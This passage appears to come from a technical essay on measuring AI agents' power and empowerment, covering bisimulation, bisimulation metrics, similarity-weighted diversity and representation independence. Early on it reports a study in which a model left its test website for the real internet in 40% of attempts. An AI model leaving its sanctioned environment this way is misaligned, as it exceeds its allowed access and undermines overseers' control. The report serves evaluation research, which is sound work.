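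Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on gridworlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the game's code supplies the true states. They used a language model to reword the state descriptions. In the gridworld, counting each string as a separate state gave a typical error of 0.302 bits per state, compared with 0.048 bits for EELMA. In the puzzle, the errors were 0.438 and 0.127 bits. So the network merged paraphrases well in settings where the correct answer was known.

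Websites and customer-service tools have no such list, so which outcomes count as different depends on which texts the network represents as similar. In one set of web-browsing tasks, the model Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly but had high empowerment. Song and colleagues found that in 40% of its attempts it had left the test site for the real internet, where it reached many different but irrelevant pages. In a set of simulated retail tasks, all three models tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the smaller models had higher empowerment. They made up a variety of invalid requests, and each kind returned a different error message.

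An evaluator could fix the second problem by treating all error messages as one state, but only after deciding that the differences between them don't matter. The first problem is harder to dismiss as an error in the score. Song and colleagues say the excursions artificially inflated the estimate, but also describe the excursions as genuine control that was irrelevant to the task. Someone who worries about agents escaping from a test environment would want the score to rise when one does.

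The method did pick out one change in access that people would also count as a gain in power. Song and colleagues made an online shop's administration page require a login and hid the username and password elsewhere on the site. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Without any information that logging in was important, the method gave typing valid credentials an average score of 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones −0.094 bits. The minus sign comes from the approximation.

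Here the evaluator, rather than the agent or the website, defines the states by picking the network that determines which texts are alike. The evaluator can apply the same network to every agent, which is an advantage over relying on each agent's own sensors. But Song and colleagues report that the accuracy of the estimates depends on which network they start from, and that a small network sometimes gives more accurate ones than larger networks do. On the games, they could tell which network was best by comparing the estimates with the true states.

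## Merging states that behave alike

Song and colleagues relied on a network to judge which texts describe the same situation. Computer scientists have a stricter test, called bisimulation, which compares what can happen from each state. It puts states in the same group if they have the same label and every action leads from them to the same groups with the same probabilities. A label records a difference that the modeller has decided to count from the start, such as a colour, a sensor reading or a reward. In symbols, s and s′ belong together when label(s) = label(s′) and

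P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every action a and every group C,

where P(C | s, a) is the total probability of landing anywhere in C. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that dates from 2004, state this definition with rewards as the labels. They credit it to Givan, Dean and Greig, who compared several notions of equivalence in 2003 and judged this one the most suitable for MDPs.

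More than one grouping can pass the test. For example, putting every state in its own group always passes. The useful grouping is the one with the fewest groups, and an algorithm called partition refinement finds it by starting with a single group and splitting only the groups that fail.

### Partition refinement on the fork

In the fork with the lamp, suppose L is labelled red, R1 and R2 blue, and the start white. The algorithm puts all four states in one group and splits it by label into {start}, {L} and {R1, R2}. Next it checks where each action leads from the members of each group. From R1 and R2, every action leads to the blue group with certainty, because the agent stays where it is. No group needs further splitting, so the algorithm stops.

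Differences in transitions can also split a group. Suppose the labels record only whether the agent has reached the right-hand end, so the start and L are both red. Splitting by label gives {start, L} and {R1, R2}. Going right takes the agent from the start to the blue group but leaves it in place at L, so the next round separates the start from L. This gives the same three groups as before.

The quotient is the smaller model that treats each group as one state. If a draught controls the lamp, going right leads to R1 or R2 with probability 1/2 each, so it always leads to the blue group. If the agent has a switch, both right-hand buttons lead to the blue group, so they are duplicates, which change none of the scores. In both cases the quotient is the original fork. The agent can reach two ends, its empowerment is 1 bit if its sensors show the group, and its POWER is 2/3 if each group has one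 random reward.

If the labels are serial numbers instead of colours, so that R1 has the label 1 and R2 has the label 2, the two states no longer share a label. Nothing merges, and all the scores return to their old values.

| Labels | What sets the lamp | End groups in reach | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Draught | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| Colours | Switch | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
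| Serial numbers | Draught | 3 | 1 bit | 31/48 |
| Serial numbers | Switch | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3/4 |

Refinement cannot detect that a serial number is unimportant, because the labels are part of its input. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) describes an algorithm that finds the coarsest suitable refinement of any starting partition. According to *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022), virtually all known bisimulation algorithms refine an initial partition in this way. The modeller chooses that partition, and can give each serial number its own label or give every state the same one. With a single label, all states merge.

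### Clocks and logs

Refinement also removes many of the extra states that a clock or a log adds. With ten steps and a choice of left, right or wait, the fork with a clock had 31 states. If the labels record only the place, the ten versions of L merge into one group, and so do the ten versions of R.

The versions of the start don't merge. At step 10 the agent can no longer go anywhere, so the start at step 10 differs from all the others. The next round separates the start at step 9, because waiting there leads to step 10. Each round splits off one more version, and after ten rounds there are 11 groups for the start and 13 in all. Every round except the last splits at least one group, so a list of |S| states never needs more than |S| − 1 splitting rounds. *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives this bound for its own version of the algorithm.

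A full log of the agent's presses had 88,573 states, which merge into the same 13 groups. The groups still depend on the deadline, which is a real feature of this model because an agent that waits too long loses both roads. If the agent could still move after the clock stopped, all the versions of the start would merge too, leaving three groups.

### Why optimal values survive

Suppose a goal gives the same reward to every member of a group. We can calculate its optimal values by starting with V₀ = 0 everywhere and repeating

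Vₙ₊₁(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ_C P(C | s, a) · Vₙ(C).

V₀ has a single value on each group. If Vₙ does too, the sum can run over groups instead of states, and every term on the right is the same for all members of a group, so Vₙ₊₁ also has a single value on each group. The quotient has the same rewards and the same probabilities between groups, so it gives the same numbers in every round. These numbers converge to the optimal values, so for every goal that is constant on groups, the optimal value of a state equals that of its group in the quotient.

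This equality still holds after averaging over goals, so if a modeller draws random goals for the groups, POWER is the same in the original model and in the quotient, however many copies of a state the original contains. The merged river bank fails the test because walking inland leads home from one bank and to the town from the other. Refinement would have kept the two banks separate.

The same induction shows that any fixed sequence of actions gives the same distribution of labels from two bisimilar states, so empowerment over labels is equal at both. But bisimulation is a stricter condition than equal empowerment. Suppose that in one world a coin toss sends the agent to one of two junctions with the same label. At one junction the buttons work normally, and at the other they are swapped. In a second world, the agent always reaches the same junction, where each button leads to L or R at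 random. Every plan fixed in advance gives L half the time in both worlds, but the two starting states are not bisimilar. An agent that sees only labels can't use the difference, but one that sees which junction it has reached can always get the better end in the first world, so its POWER is 2/3 there and 1/2 in the second.

Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compare bisimulation with the looser test, which they call trace equivalence. Two states are trace equivalent if every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities for what the agent observes. They show that the relationship between the two tests depends on how much of the state the agent can observe.

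### Matching actions as well as states

Bisimulation compares actions by name, so it treats a place and its mirror image as different. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, removes this restriction with MDP homomorphisms, which map a model to a smaller one and may rename the actions differently in each state. In his example, a gridworld is symmetric about a diagonal, so going east from square A is equivalent to going north from its mirror image B. A homomorphism must preserve labels, and each action must lead to the same merged states, with the same probabilities, as its renamed version. Homomorphisms preserve optimal values because the maximum over actions doesn't depend on their names.

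Homomorphisms can merge states that a measure of power should keep apart. Suppose a hall has a left door and a right door that open into mirror-image rooms. From the left doorway, going east leads to a window seat and going west leads to a desk. From the right doorway, the directions are swapped. Each state is labelled "hall", "doorway", "window" or "desk". Bisimulation merges the two window seats and the two desks but not the doorways, because going east leads to a window seat from one and a desk from the other. A homomorphism pairs east in one room with west in the other, so it merges the doorways too. Both doors then lead to the same merged state, and the agent's one-step empowerment in the hall falls from 1 bit to 0.

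The choice between the rooms may matter to someone who works in one of them. If every group contains a place and its mirror image, merging lowers a noiseless agent's empowerment by at most 1 bit, because it at most halves the number of places the agent can reach. Labelling each place with its wing of the building would prevent the merger, but the modeller would then again be deciding which differences count.

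Merging mirror images can also credit an agent with control that it lacks. Suppose the wind blows the agent into one of the two rooms and it can't tell which. Whether it goes east or west, it has an even chance of reaching the window or the desk, so it has 0 bits of empowerment over where it ends up. The merged model has a single room where one action leads to the window and another leads to the desk, which gives 1 bit. Renaming the actions this way assumes that the agent knows which room it is in.

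### States that are nearly alike

A tiny change in the dynamics can break exact equivalence. Suppose the floor at R1 slopes, so that at each step the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding to L. R1 and R2 are both blue, but they are no longer bisimilar, because R2 never leads to the red group. With a switch for the lamp, γ = 0.99 and one random reward per group, POWER at the start rises from 2/3 to about 3/4. It stays at 2/3 if the modeller instead draws one reward per label.

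Ferns and colleagues make the same complaint about probabilities estimated from experiments, since a small change in an estimate can separate two states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact methods find nothing to merge in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike.

A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance between states. Ferns and colleagues define it by an equation in which the distance appears on both sides:

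d(s, s′) = max over a of [(1−γ) · |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · T_d(s, s′, a)].

T_d is the smallest total needed to turn the next-state probabilities of s into those of s′, if moving an amount p of probability from state x to state y adds p · d(x, y) to the total. Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from a distance of 0 everywhere, gives the solution. In the solution, two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

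We can remove the goal from the formula by replacing the reward difference with 0 for states that share a label and 1 for states that don't. The distance between L and R2 is then 1. For the sloping floor, with a chance ε of sliding at each step, the equation becomes d = γ[(1−ε)d + ε], so the distance between R1 and R2 is γε/(1−γ+γε).

| Chance of sliding per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
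|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.000009 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| One in a hundred | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Ferns and colleagues prove that (1−γ) times the difference between two states' optimal values is at most the distance d between them. With the label version of the distance, this holds for every goal whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on labels. If we average over such goals, two states with the same label therefore differ in POWER by at most d/γ.

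However, the distance depends heavily on the discount factor. As γ approaches 1, the distance between R1 and R2 approaches 1 for any slope, because the agent eventually ends up at L and later steps count almost as much as early ones. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) studies the case γ = 1 by treating the distance as the outcome of a game. A challenger picks one of two states and an action there. A matcher answers with an action in the other state and pairs up the possible next states as favourably as it can. The challenger collects the difference in rewards, and the game continues from the new pair of states. The distance is the total that the challenger can collect. At the mirror-image doorways, the matcher answers east with west, so the challenger collects nothing and the distance is 0. On the sloping floor without discounting,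 the challenger waits for the agent to slide and then collects 1 at every step forever, so the distance is infinite.

### Tolerances and costs

To turn distances between states back into groups, a modeller has to set a tolerance. Ferns and colleagues pick some seed states and put every state within the tolerance of a seed into its group. They note that the quality of the groups depends on the choice of seeds. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.0001 guarantees that a group's optimal value is within 2 of each member's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

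That dependence is hard to avoid, because two states can each be close to a third without being close to each other. *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (2021) describes a refinement algorithm in which members of a group share a label and their probabilities of moving to each group differ by at most a set amount, summed over all groups. Suppose three blue ends have a 0%, 1% and 2% chance per step of sliding to L, and the allowed total is 0.02. The middle end can be grouped with either of the others, but all three can't be grouped together, so two modellers with the same model and tolerance can end up with different groups.

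Finding the smallest approximate model is also hard to compute. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Exact refinement is much cheaper. Ferns and colleagues put its cost at the order of |A||S|³ operations for |A| actions and |S| states, or 5 billion for 1,000 states and five actions. They put the cost of the metric at the order of

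|A| · |S|⁴ · log|S| · (ln δ / ln γ)

for an accuracy of δ. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is millions of times as many operations for the same model. They also offer a cheaper metric that starts from the exact groups, and it ran 100 to 10,000 times faster in their tests. But it treats R1 and R2 as entirely different destinations, so it puts them 0.99 apart even when the chance of sliding is one in a million.

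All these methods need more computation as the number of states grows, and each yes-or-no detail added to a description doubles that number. Forty such details give about a trillion states. Modellers can store such a model compactly as a set of variables, but Even-Dar and Mansour report that Givan and his co-authors proved exact minimization NP-hard for models in this form.

Researchers have reduced the computation by comparing states under one fixed policy. Zurek and colleagues review several such metrics, which others have used to train neural networks to represent states. One of them, MICo, reduces the computation further by pairing the next states at random instead of finding the optimal transport. These metrics are useful for evaluating or improving a particular policy but unsuitable for measuring power. If the start of the fork and L share a label and the policy always goes left, the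 distance between them is 0, although the agent has a choice at the start and none at L.

### The bucket of water

Bisimulation leaves the choice of labels to the modeller, and researchers on side effects have argued about whether anyone can make that choice without knowing what people value. Krakovna uses a swimming-pool example from a post by Armstrong (2019), *Reversible changes*. A robot taking its fastest route through a shallow pool would kick a bucket of water into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. Whether refilling the bucket from the pool undoes the change depends on the label. If the label records only the volume, the refilled bucket is in the same group as the original. If it records the salts, restoring the bucket takes a lot of work, and if it records the individual molecules, restoring it is impossible.

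Turner replied that the robot would walk around the bucket, because kicking it changes the attainable value for most goals. He repeated that AUP doesn't need to consider molecules. Armstrong answered that a robot sometimes has to kick the bucket. Almost every action does irreparable harm according to some goal, so a robot that avoided all such harm would never act.

Krakovna thought the dispute about molecules distracted from Armstrong's main point. In her view, a measure can be invariant across all descriptions consistent with the true human reward, meaning those that distinguish any two states people value differently. All of these descriptions separate precious water from ordinary water. But a measure that ignores human values has no access to the true reward, so it is not guaranteed to use one of these descriptions, and it may give the same penalty whether the water is precious or ordinary.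 Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner also found it cogent, but he saw a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure has to achieve.

The fork shows that consistency alone is not enough for invariance. If nobody cares about the lamp, the colours and the serial numbers are both consistent with the true reward, but with a switch the colours give a POWER of 2/3 and the serial numbers give 3/4. The scores match only if both modellers draw goals for the coarsest consistent grouping and apply those goals to the finer one. Finding that grouping requires knowing exactly which differences people care about.

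Two other commenters tried to avoid relying on human preferences. michaelcohen argued that many goals need the water only as a means, and for those goals losing it is about as bad as having to replace it. AUP would then penalize spilling an expensive mixture more than spilling a cheap one. Donald Hobson imagined that someone will later pour the water into a nuclear reactor, which explodes if the salts are wrong. Partition refinement separates the two buckets in his case even if the labels record only whether the reactor is intact, because pouring in the two kinds of water leads to different groups. If the water can only go into the pool, the buckets stay in the same group.

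Consequences of this kind don't help with another of Armstrong's cases, in which the bucket holds the water from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died. If she cares about that particular water, ordinary bathwater is no substitute, even if nothing else that happens later depends on which water is in the bucket. In that case, refinement separates the two states only if their labels already differ.

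Armstrong agreed with Krakovna that an impact measure needs only part of people's preferences, and noted that people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. A labelling requires less from people than a reward function, since they can label the lamp without deciding whether lit is better than dark. But once the lamp is labelled, a lit and a dark lamp again count as no more alike in the scores than the two ends of the fork.

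## Counting options by how different they are

Under bisimulation, the two versions of R count as two full options if the labels record the lamp, and as one if they don't. A modeller who thinks the lamp matters a little may want to keep both states but count them as something between one and two options, because they are alike. Economists have worked on the same problem for decades with buses, and ecologists with species.

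### A bus in another colour

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule for predicting choices. Each option s has a positive value v(s), and a person picks s from a set A with probability

v(s) / Σₜ v(t), where the sum runs over all options t in A.

Suppose a traveller takes the train half the time and a blue bus half the time, so the two have equal values. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. Luce's rule now gives each option a third, so the train's share falls from a half to a third. But a traveller who doesn't care about colour would still take the train half the time. Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) treats it as the main shortcoming of Luce's rule.

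The mistake comes from assuming that liking one bus tells us nothing about liking the other. Daniel McFadden and others derived Luce's rule from a model in which each option's appeal is a fixed part plus an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, and the traveller takes the most appealing option. The IID reward prior likewise draws the rewards of R1 and R2 independently, which is why the chosen split cut the share of goals that favour going left from half to a third.

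The obvious remedy is to let tastes for similar options go together. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed a practical way of estimating choices that allows for such correlation. In the fork with a lamp switch, suppose the three rewards follow standard normal distributions, r₁ and r₂ have correlation ρ, and r_L is independent of both. The expected highest of three normal variables with equal means is the sum of the standard deviations of their pairwise differences, divided by 2√(2π). Here that gives

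average best reward = (2 + √(1−ρ)) / (2√π).

| Correlation between r₁ and r₂ | Average best reward | Share of goals for which left is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.846 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.764 | 0.385 |
| 0.9 | 0.653 | 0.449 |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.500 |

As ρ rises to 1, both columns move smoothly to the values for the fork without a lamp, but the average best reward moves slowly. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the second version of R adds a tenth as much as an unrelated third end would.

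In the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, a person first picks an attribute in proportion to its value and then picks an option that has it. If "bus" is worth 3 and "train" is worth 2, people take a bus 60% of the time whether there is one bus or three, and each of three buses is chosen 20% of the time. The rule also covers options that partly overlap, such as when one airline flies to two destinations and two rivals each fly to a different one of them. A traveller who cares only about the destinations, and equally about both, picks the first airline three times in four against either rival alone, but only half the time when both rivals are available. Luce's rule would predict three times in five.

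They define two options as duplicates if swapping one for the other does not change the chance of choosing any of the remaining options. Whether two options are duplicates depends on the person's choices. For example, the buses are not duplicates for a traveller who loves red. By their theorem, the relevant attributes can be recovered from observed choices if the data cover a wide enough variety of options. The theorem can't be applied to a list of states alone, because the list contains no data on choices.

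### Ranking sets of options by size

Economists and philosophers who study freedom of choice want to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer, regardless of what the person prefers. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in 1990 that the only way to meet three reasonable-looking conditions is to rank sets by their number of options. The first condition, which van Hees calls "Indifference Between No-choice Situations" in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, is that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more.

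The third condition gives an implausible result when some options are nearly alike. By the first condition, someone who can only take a train has as much freedom as someone who can only take a blue bus. By the third, adding a red bus to both sets must preserve the tie, so a choice between a train and a red bus gives no more freedom than a choice between a blue bus and a red one. Noiseless empowerment and POWER under an IID prior satisfy all three conditions for choices among end states, because both depend only on how many end states there are.

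Pattanaik and Xu revised their approach in *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000), which ranks sets of options by a score that accounts for similarity. Any two options are either similar or not, and a set's score is the smallest number of groups it can be divided into so that all members of each group are similar to one another. Two buses make one group, and a train and a bus make two.

As with approximate bisimulation, there is sometimes more than one way to form the groups. A mid-blue bus may be similar to both a light blue one and a dark blue one that are not similar to each other. It can be grouped with either, and the score is 2 both ways. A slightly different shade can still change the score by a whole option, because two buses are either similar or not.

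### An effective number of options

Ecologists have the same trouble with species. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, complain that the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Their own measure takes the share pᵢ of each species in the community and a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for each pair, where 1 means identical. From these they calculate how ordinary each species is, meaning the average similarity between one of its members and an individual picked at random:

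(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ.

The diversity of order q is

D = [Σᵢ pᵢ · (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1)]^(1/(1−q)),

where a higher q gives less influence to rare species. The result is an effective number: a community with D = 18.2 is slightly more diverse than one with 18 equally common species that have nothing in common. At q = 0 the formula reduces to Σᵢ pᵢ/(Zp)ᵢ.

For the fork, let the three ends L, R1 and R2 have equal shares of 1/3. R1 and R2 have similarity z to each other and none to L. Then L has ordinariness 1/3, and R1 and R2 each have (1+z)/3, so

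D = 1 + 1/(1+z) + 1/(1+z) = 1 + 2/(1+z).

The effective number of ends is 3 if the two versions of R have nothing in common, 2.33 if their similarity z is 0.5, 2.05 if z is 0.9, and 2 if they are identical, so nobody has to decide whether to merge them.

In ecology the shares come from the community itself, but options have no abundances, so the modeller has to choose the weights. Equal weights work in this example at q = 0, but at other orders they make the score depend again on how the options are listed. At q = 1 and z = 1, equal weights give a score of 1.89 instead of 2, and with 99 identical versions of R the score is 1.06. A duplicate "left" button had the same effect on the information an agent sends when it presses every button equally often.

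The remedy is again to take the maximum over weights. If L has a weight of (1+z)/(3+z) and each version of R has a weight of 1/(3+z), all three ends are equally ordinary, and D is 1 + 2/(1+z) at every order. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) proves more generally that, for any symmetric table of similarities, a single set of weights gives the highest diversity at all orders.

With these weights, adding similar versions of an end has a limited effect. If an end has k versions, all with similarity z to one another, they count as k/(1 + (k−1)z) options, which never exceeds 1/z. At z = 0.9, any number of lamps, switches and lampshades adds at most 0.11 of an option. The two-road junction with three parking spaces at one end, which beat the three-road junction on POWER and empowerment, now counts as 1 + 3/(1+2z) options. It still beats the three-road junction only if the similarity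 z between the spaces is below 0.25.

Small differences also have small effects. Leinster and Cobbold describe a community with three unrelated species in shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If taxonomists divide the most common species into two equal halves and treat them as unrelated, the diversity of order ∞ doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. With a similarity of 0.9 between the halves, it rises only to 1.75. The sloping floor that made R1 and R2 differ by a one-in-a-million chance also has little effect. If their similarity is 1 minus the bisimulation distance of 0.0001, the fork has 2.00005 options, whereas under exact merging the slope raised POWER from 2/3 to about 3/4.

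### Options on a beach

Similarities can also stop the count from growing without limit as a grid gets finer. Leinster and Cobbold suggest turning a distance d into a similarity e^(−ud), where u is a constant. Write ℓ for 1/u, the distance over which similarity falls to 37%. With n equally spaced points along a line and a similarity z between neighbours, the maximum effective number is

1 + (n−1)(1−z)/(1+z).

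On the 200-metre beach with ℓ = 1 metre, this gives 93.4 options when the points are 1 metre apart, 100.9 at 10 centimetres and 101.0 at 1 centimetre, while the plain count rises from 201 to 20,001. *Spread* (2012) notes that the ordinary way of measuring diversity amounts to placing all the points infinitely far apart, which is why a plain count treats two spots a centimetre apart as unrelated.

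The choice of ℓ, like the choice of cell width, can change which region ranks higher. Suppose we measure distance on the lawn along its sides, so that similarities along the two sides multiply. At ℓ = 1 metre, the lawn has 36 options and the beach has 101, but at ℓ = 10 centimetres, the lawn has 2,601 and the beach has 1,001.

### Where the similarities come from

A similarity table also depends on how we describe the world. Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) lists several ways to fill one in, including genetic overlap, taxonomy and the proportion of traits on which two species agree. Suppose we compare the two versions of R on ten traits, and they differ only in whether the lamp is lit. Their similarity is 0.9, and together they count as 1.05 options. If we replace "lit" with five traits that always go together, such as bright, warm and visible from the road, the similarity falls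 to 9/14 and they count as 1.22. Splitting a trait raises the count, as splitting a state did before, but by less.

The choice of similarities can reverse a ranking in real data too. Leinster and Cobbold compare butterflies caught in the canopy of an Ecuadorian rainforest with those caught below it. If all species are treated as unrelated, the canopy is at least as diverse as the lower level at every order. If species in the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, the lower level is more diverse at orders above about 1, because most of the canopy butterflies belong to one genus. They admit that 0.5 is arbitrary, but argue that refusing to choose a value amounts to choosing 0, which throws away what taxonomists know.

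They accept that this account makes diversity subjective, and count that as an advantage. Two strains of a malaria parasite can look almost identical across the whole genome but differ a great deal in the part that the immune system recognizes, so a researcher who studies immunity should compare only that part. This approach works well for an ecologist with a stated question, but less well for someone who wants to compare the power of a person and a machine without first agreeing on what matters.

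The same number can also have different effects in different formulas. In the table of correlated rewards, a correlation of 0.5 means that the second version of R raises the average best reward by 71% as much as an unrelated end would. With a similarity of 0.5, it raises the effective number by 33% as much.

### Similarity in scores for agents

No published version of empowerment or of the reachable-state count seems to use this kind of diversity, although ordinary empowerment would benefit from it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that in continuous worlds an agent can have any number of distinguishable skills whose outcomes all lie within a tiny distance of one another. As the number of skills grows, the agent's empowerment grows without limit, but its choice of skill makes almost no difference to any reward that varies smoothly.

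The closest applications score what an agent does. *Geometric Entropic Exploration* (2021) encourages exploration with an entropy that accounts for similarity between states. This entropy is the logarithm of Leinster and Cobbold's diversity of order 1 for the states that the agent visits. It spreads the agent evenly over space instead of over a list of points, but it doesn't measure control. An agent that always goes right at the fork, where a draught sets the lamp, would score ln(2/(1+z)), or 0.69 nats (natural-log units) at z = 0, for variety it didn't cause.

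*VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) trains agents to acquire varied skills and scores them with the Vendi Score, another effective number that starts from a similarity table. Eight random skills in a small two-dimensional world scored 2.6 out of a possible 8, and eight skills trained to be distinguishable scored 7.6. The user chooses the similarity function, and this choice affected which skills the agents learned. One function produced skills that headed in different directions, and another produced skills that differed in how widely they roamed. The score gives every skill an equal weight, so it has the weakness described above that adding a duplicate can lower it. One skill for L and one for R score 2, but adding an identical second skill for R lowers the score to 1.89.

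To make empowerment allow for similarity between states, we can replace both entropies in its definition with H_Z(S) = −Σ p(s) · log₂ (Zp)ₛ and maximize H_Z(S) − H_Z(S | A) over the agent's ways of choosing A. The table compares the result with the other scores for the three ends.

| Similarity of R1 and R2 | Effective number of ends | Vendi Score | New empowerment, switch | New empowerment, draught |
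|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 2.75 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 2.16 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.89 | 1 | 1 |

The new score gives the agent partial credit for a lamp that it controls and none for a lamp that the draught controls. However, one small example is weak evidence for a general definition. The new score also loses a guarantee that ordinary empowerment has, which is that merging sensor readings can never raise it. Suppose all three ends are 90% alike, so that an agent with a switch has only 0.10 bits. A modeller who merges R1 and R2 must then say how similar the merged end is to L. If the modeller leaves that similarity at 0, the score rises to 1 bit.

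## Whether any measure on raw states can have the right invariances

Labels, features, length scales and tables of similarities all partly fix the scores, but a modeller has to supply them from outside the transition model. A measure built on raw states alone would have to stay the same under the right changes of description without this help. For most changes, there are reasons both for and against requiring this.

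### Reasons for and against ignoring each change

Renaming states, buttons or sensor codes is the least controversial case, because new names give the agent no new ability. The only reason for a measure to depend on the names is that a robot may learn one code faster than another, and so use its abilities sooner.

A second button that does the same as the first also seems worthless, but it can matter to someone who makes mistakes. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose scoring a person's power as

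I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ,

where C_g is the discounted probability that the person attains goal g. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that a reliable choice counts for more than an unreliable one. They suggest ζ = 2. Their model allows for people who choose good actions more often than bad ones, but not always. Suppose such a person presses the right one of two buttons at the fork nine times in ten. Ignoring the discount, that gives 0.70 bits. With a second "left" button, they succeed 95% of the time when they want to go left but only 82% of the time when they want to go right, and the score falls to 0.65 bits.

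Chance splits and uncontrollable variables do not change the agent's choices, which is a reason to ignore them. But a lower score may be right if somebody cares about the lamp in the draught, and a measure should not ignore an uncontrollable variable that the agent can use to learn how its buttons work.

A lamp switch or a dial gives the agent real control, though usually over something nobody cares about. Counting the switch as highly as a new road exaggerates its importance, but ignoring it conflicts with Heitzig and Potham's axiom that power must add up across independent games. If a person at the fork also has a dial with k positions, and every position is a possible goal, the dial must add log₂ k bits. It adds nothing if the only goal concerning the dial is one that every position satisfies.

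A change of coordinates alters nothing in the world, so it should not change the score, but a change in the noise the modeller assumes should. Adding a clock or a log to the state description gives the agent no new options, but some goals depend on the past and some abilities depend on the time.

The table shows which scores stay the same under each change. The results for empowerment assume that the sensors show the whole state, and rewards depend only on states. The labels in the last column leave out anything the modeller has added.

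| Change | Count of reachable states | Relative reachability | Empowerment | POWER and AUP, IID prior | POWER, one random reward per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names | same | same | same | same | same |
| Duplicate button | same | same | same | same | same |
| Chance split | changes | changes | same | changes | same |
| Uncontrollable variable with no other effects | changes | changes | same | changes | same |
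| Chosen split | changes | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Dial that the agent carries everywhere | changes | same if γᵣ = 1 | rises equally everywhere | changes | same |
| New coordinates | changes | changes | same if the noise is converted | changes | same |
| Clock | changes | changes | same | changes | same |
| Log of actions | changes | changes | changes | changes | same |

### Why ignoring copies merges everything

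The last column never changes because the modeller has decided in advance what to leave out. Without labels, a measure would have to identify copies from the transitions alone.

In the fork with a lamp switch, three buttons at the start lead to L, R1 and R2, and the agent stays wherever it arrives. R1 and R2 are the same place with the lamp lit or dark, and L is a different place, but the transition graph (the states and the probabilities of moving between them) doesn't include this information. If we swap L with R1 and rename the buttons to match, we get the same graph. A measure that uses only the graph and counts R1 and R2 as one option must therefore count L and R1 as one option.

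Even the original fork is ambiguous in this way. Suppose a corridor leads to a single room, and a switch at the entrance turns the room's lamp on or off. The agent has two buttons, which lead to the end states "room, lit" and "room, dark". If a measure ignores the lamp, this corridor must score the same as one without a lamp, where the agent has no choice. The fork has the same graph as the corridor with the lamp, so it must get that score too.

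The argument extends to every model in which all actions are available in every state. The coarsest description of such a model has one state, and every action leads back to it. In the original model, every action leads from every state to some state with probability 1, so putting all the states in a single group passes the bisimulation test when there are no labels. The original model is therefore a refinement of the one-state model. A measure that is unchanged by all such refinements and by duplicate actions must give every state in every such model the score of a model with one state and one action, so the measure is constant.

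The measure can still distinguish states that offer no actions from the rest, because the list of available actions then works as a label. Proper labels, such as the red and blue ends, prevent the collapse more usefully, but the scores then depend on them.

The collapse follows from requiring both that the measure use only the transitions and that it ignore splits the agent controls. Empowerment avoids it by dropping the second requirement. It can still ignore chance splits, because we can tell from the transitions whether the agent or chance determines the outcome, though not whether anyone cares about the outcome.

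### Representation independence in probability

Probability theory has a closely related problem. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* studies procedures that draw conclusions from statements about probabilities. Such a procedure selects some or all of the probability distributions that fit the statements, and concludes whatever is true of all the selected distributions. Plain deduction keeps every distribution that fits. The principle of maximum entropy keeps only the most spread-out one.

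In one of their examples, we know nothing about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only term in the language, maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. Suppose the language instead has the terms "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means that at least one of them is true of the object. The three terms can be true or false in eight combinations, all equally likely under maximum entropy. The object is colourful in seven of them, so the probability is 7/8.

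Halpern and Koller define a faithful translation as one that carries events from one description to another, preserves "and", "or" and "not", and adds no logical information. For example, it cannot turn two separate possibilities into one. A procedure is representation independent if every faithful translation leaves its conclusions unchanged. They also assume the procedure works for descriptions with any finite number of states, and for any combination of two descriptions.

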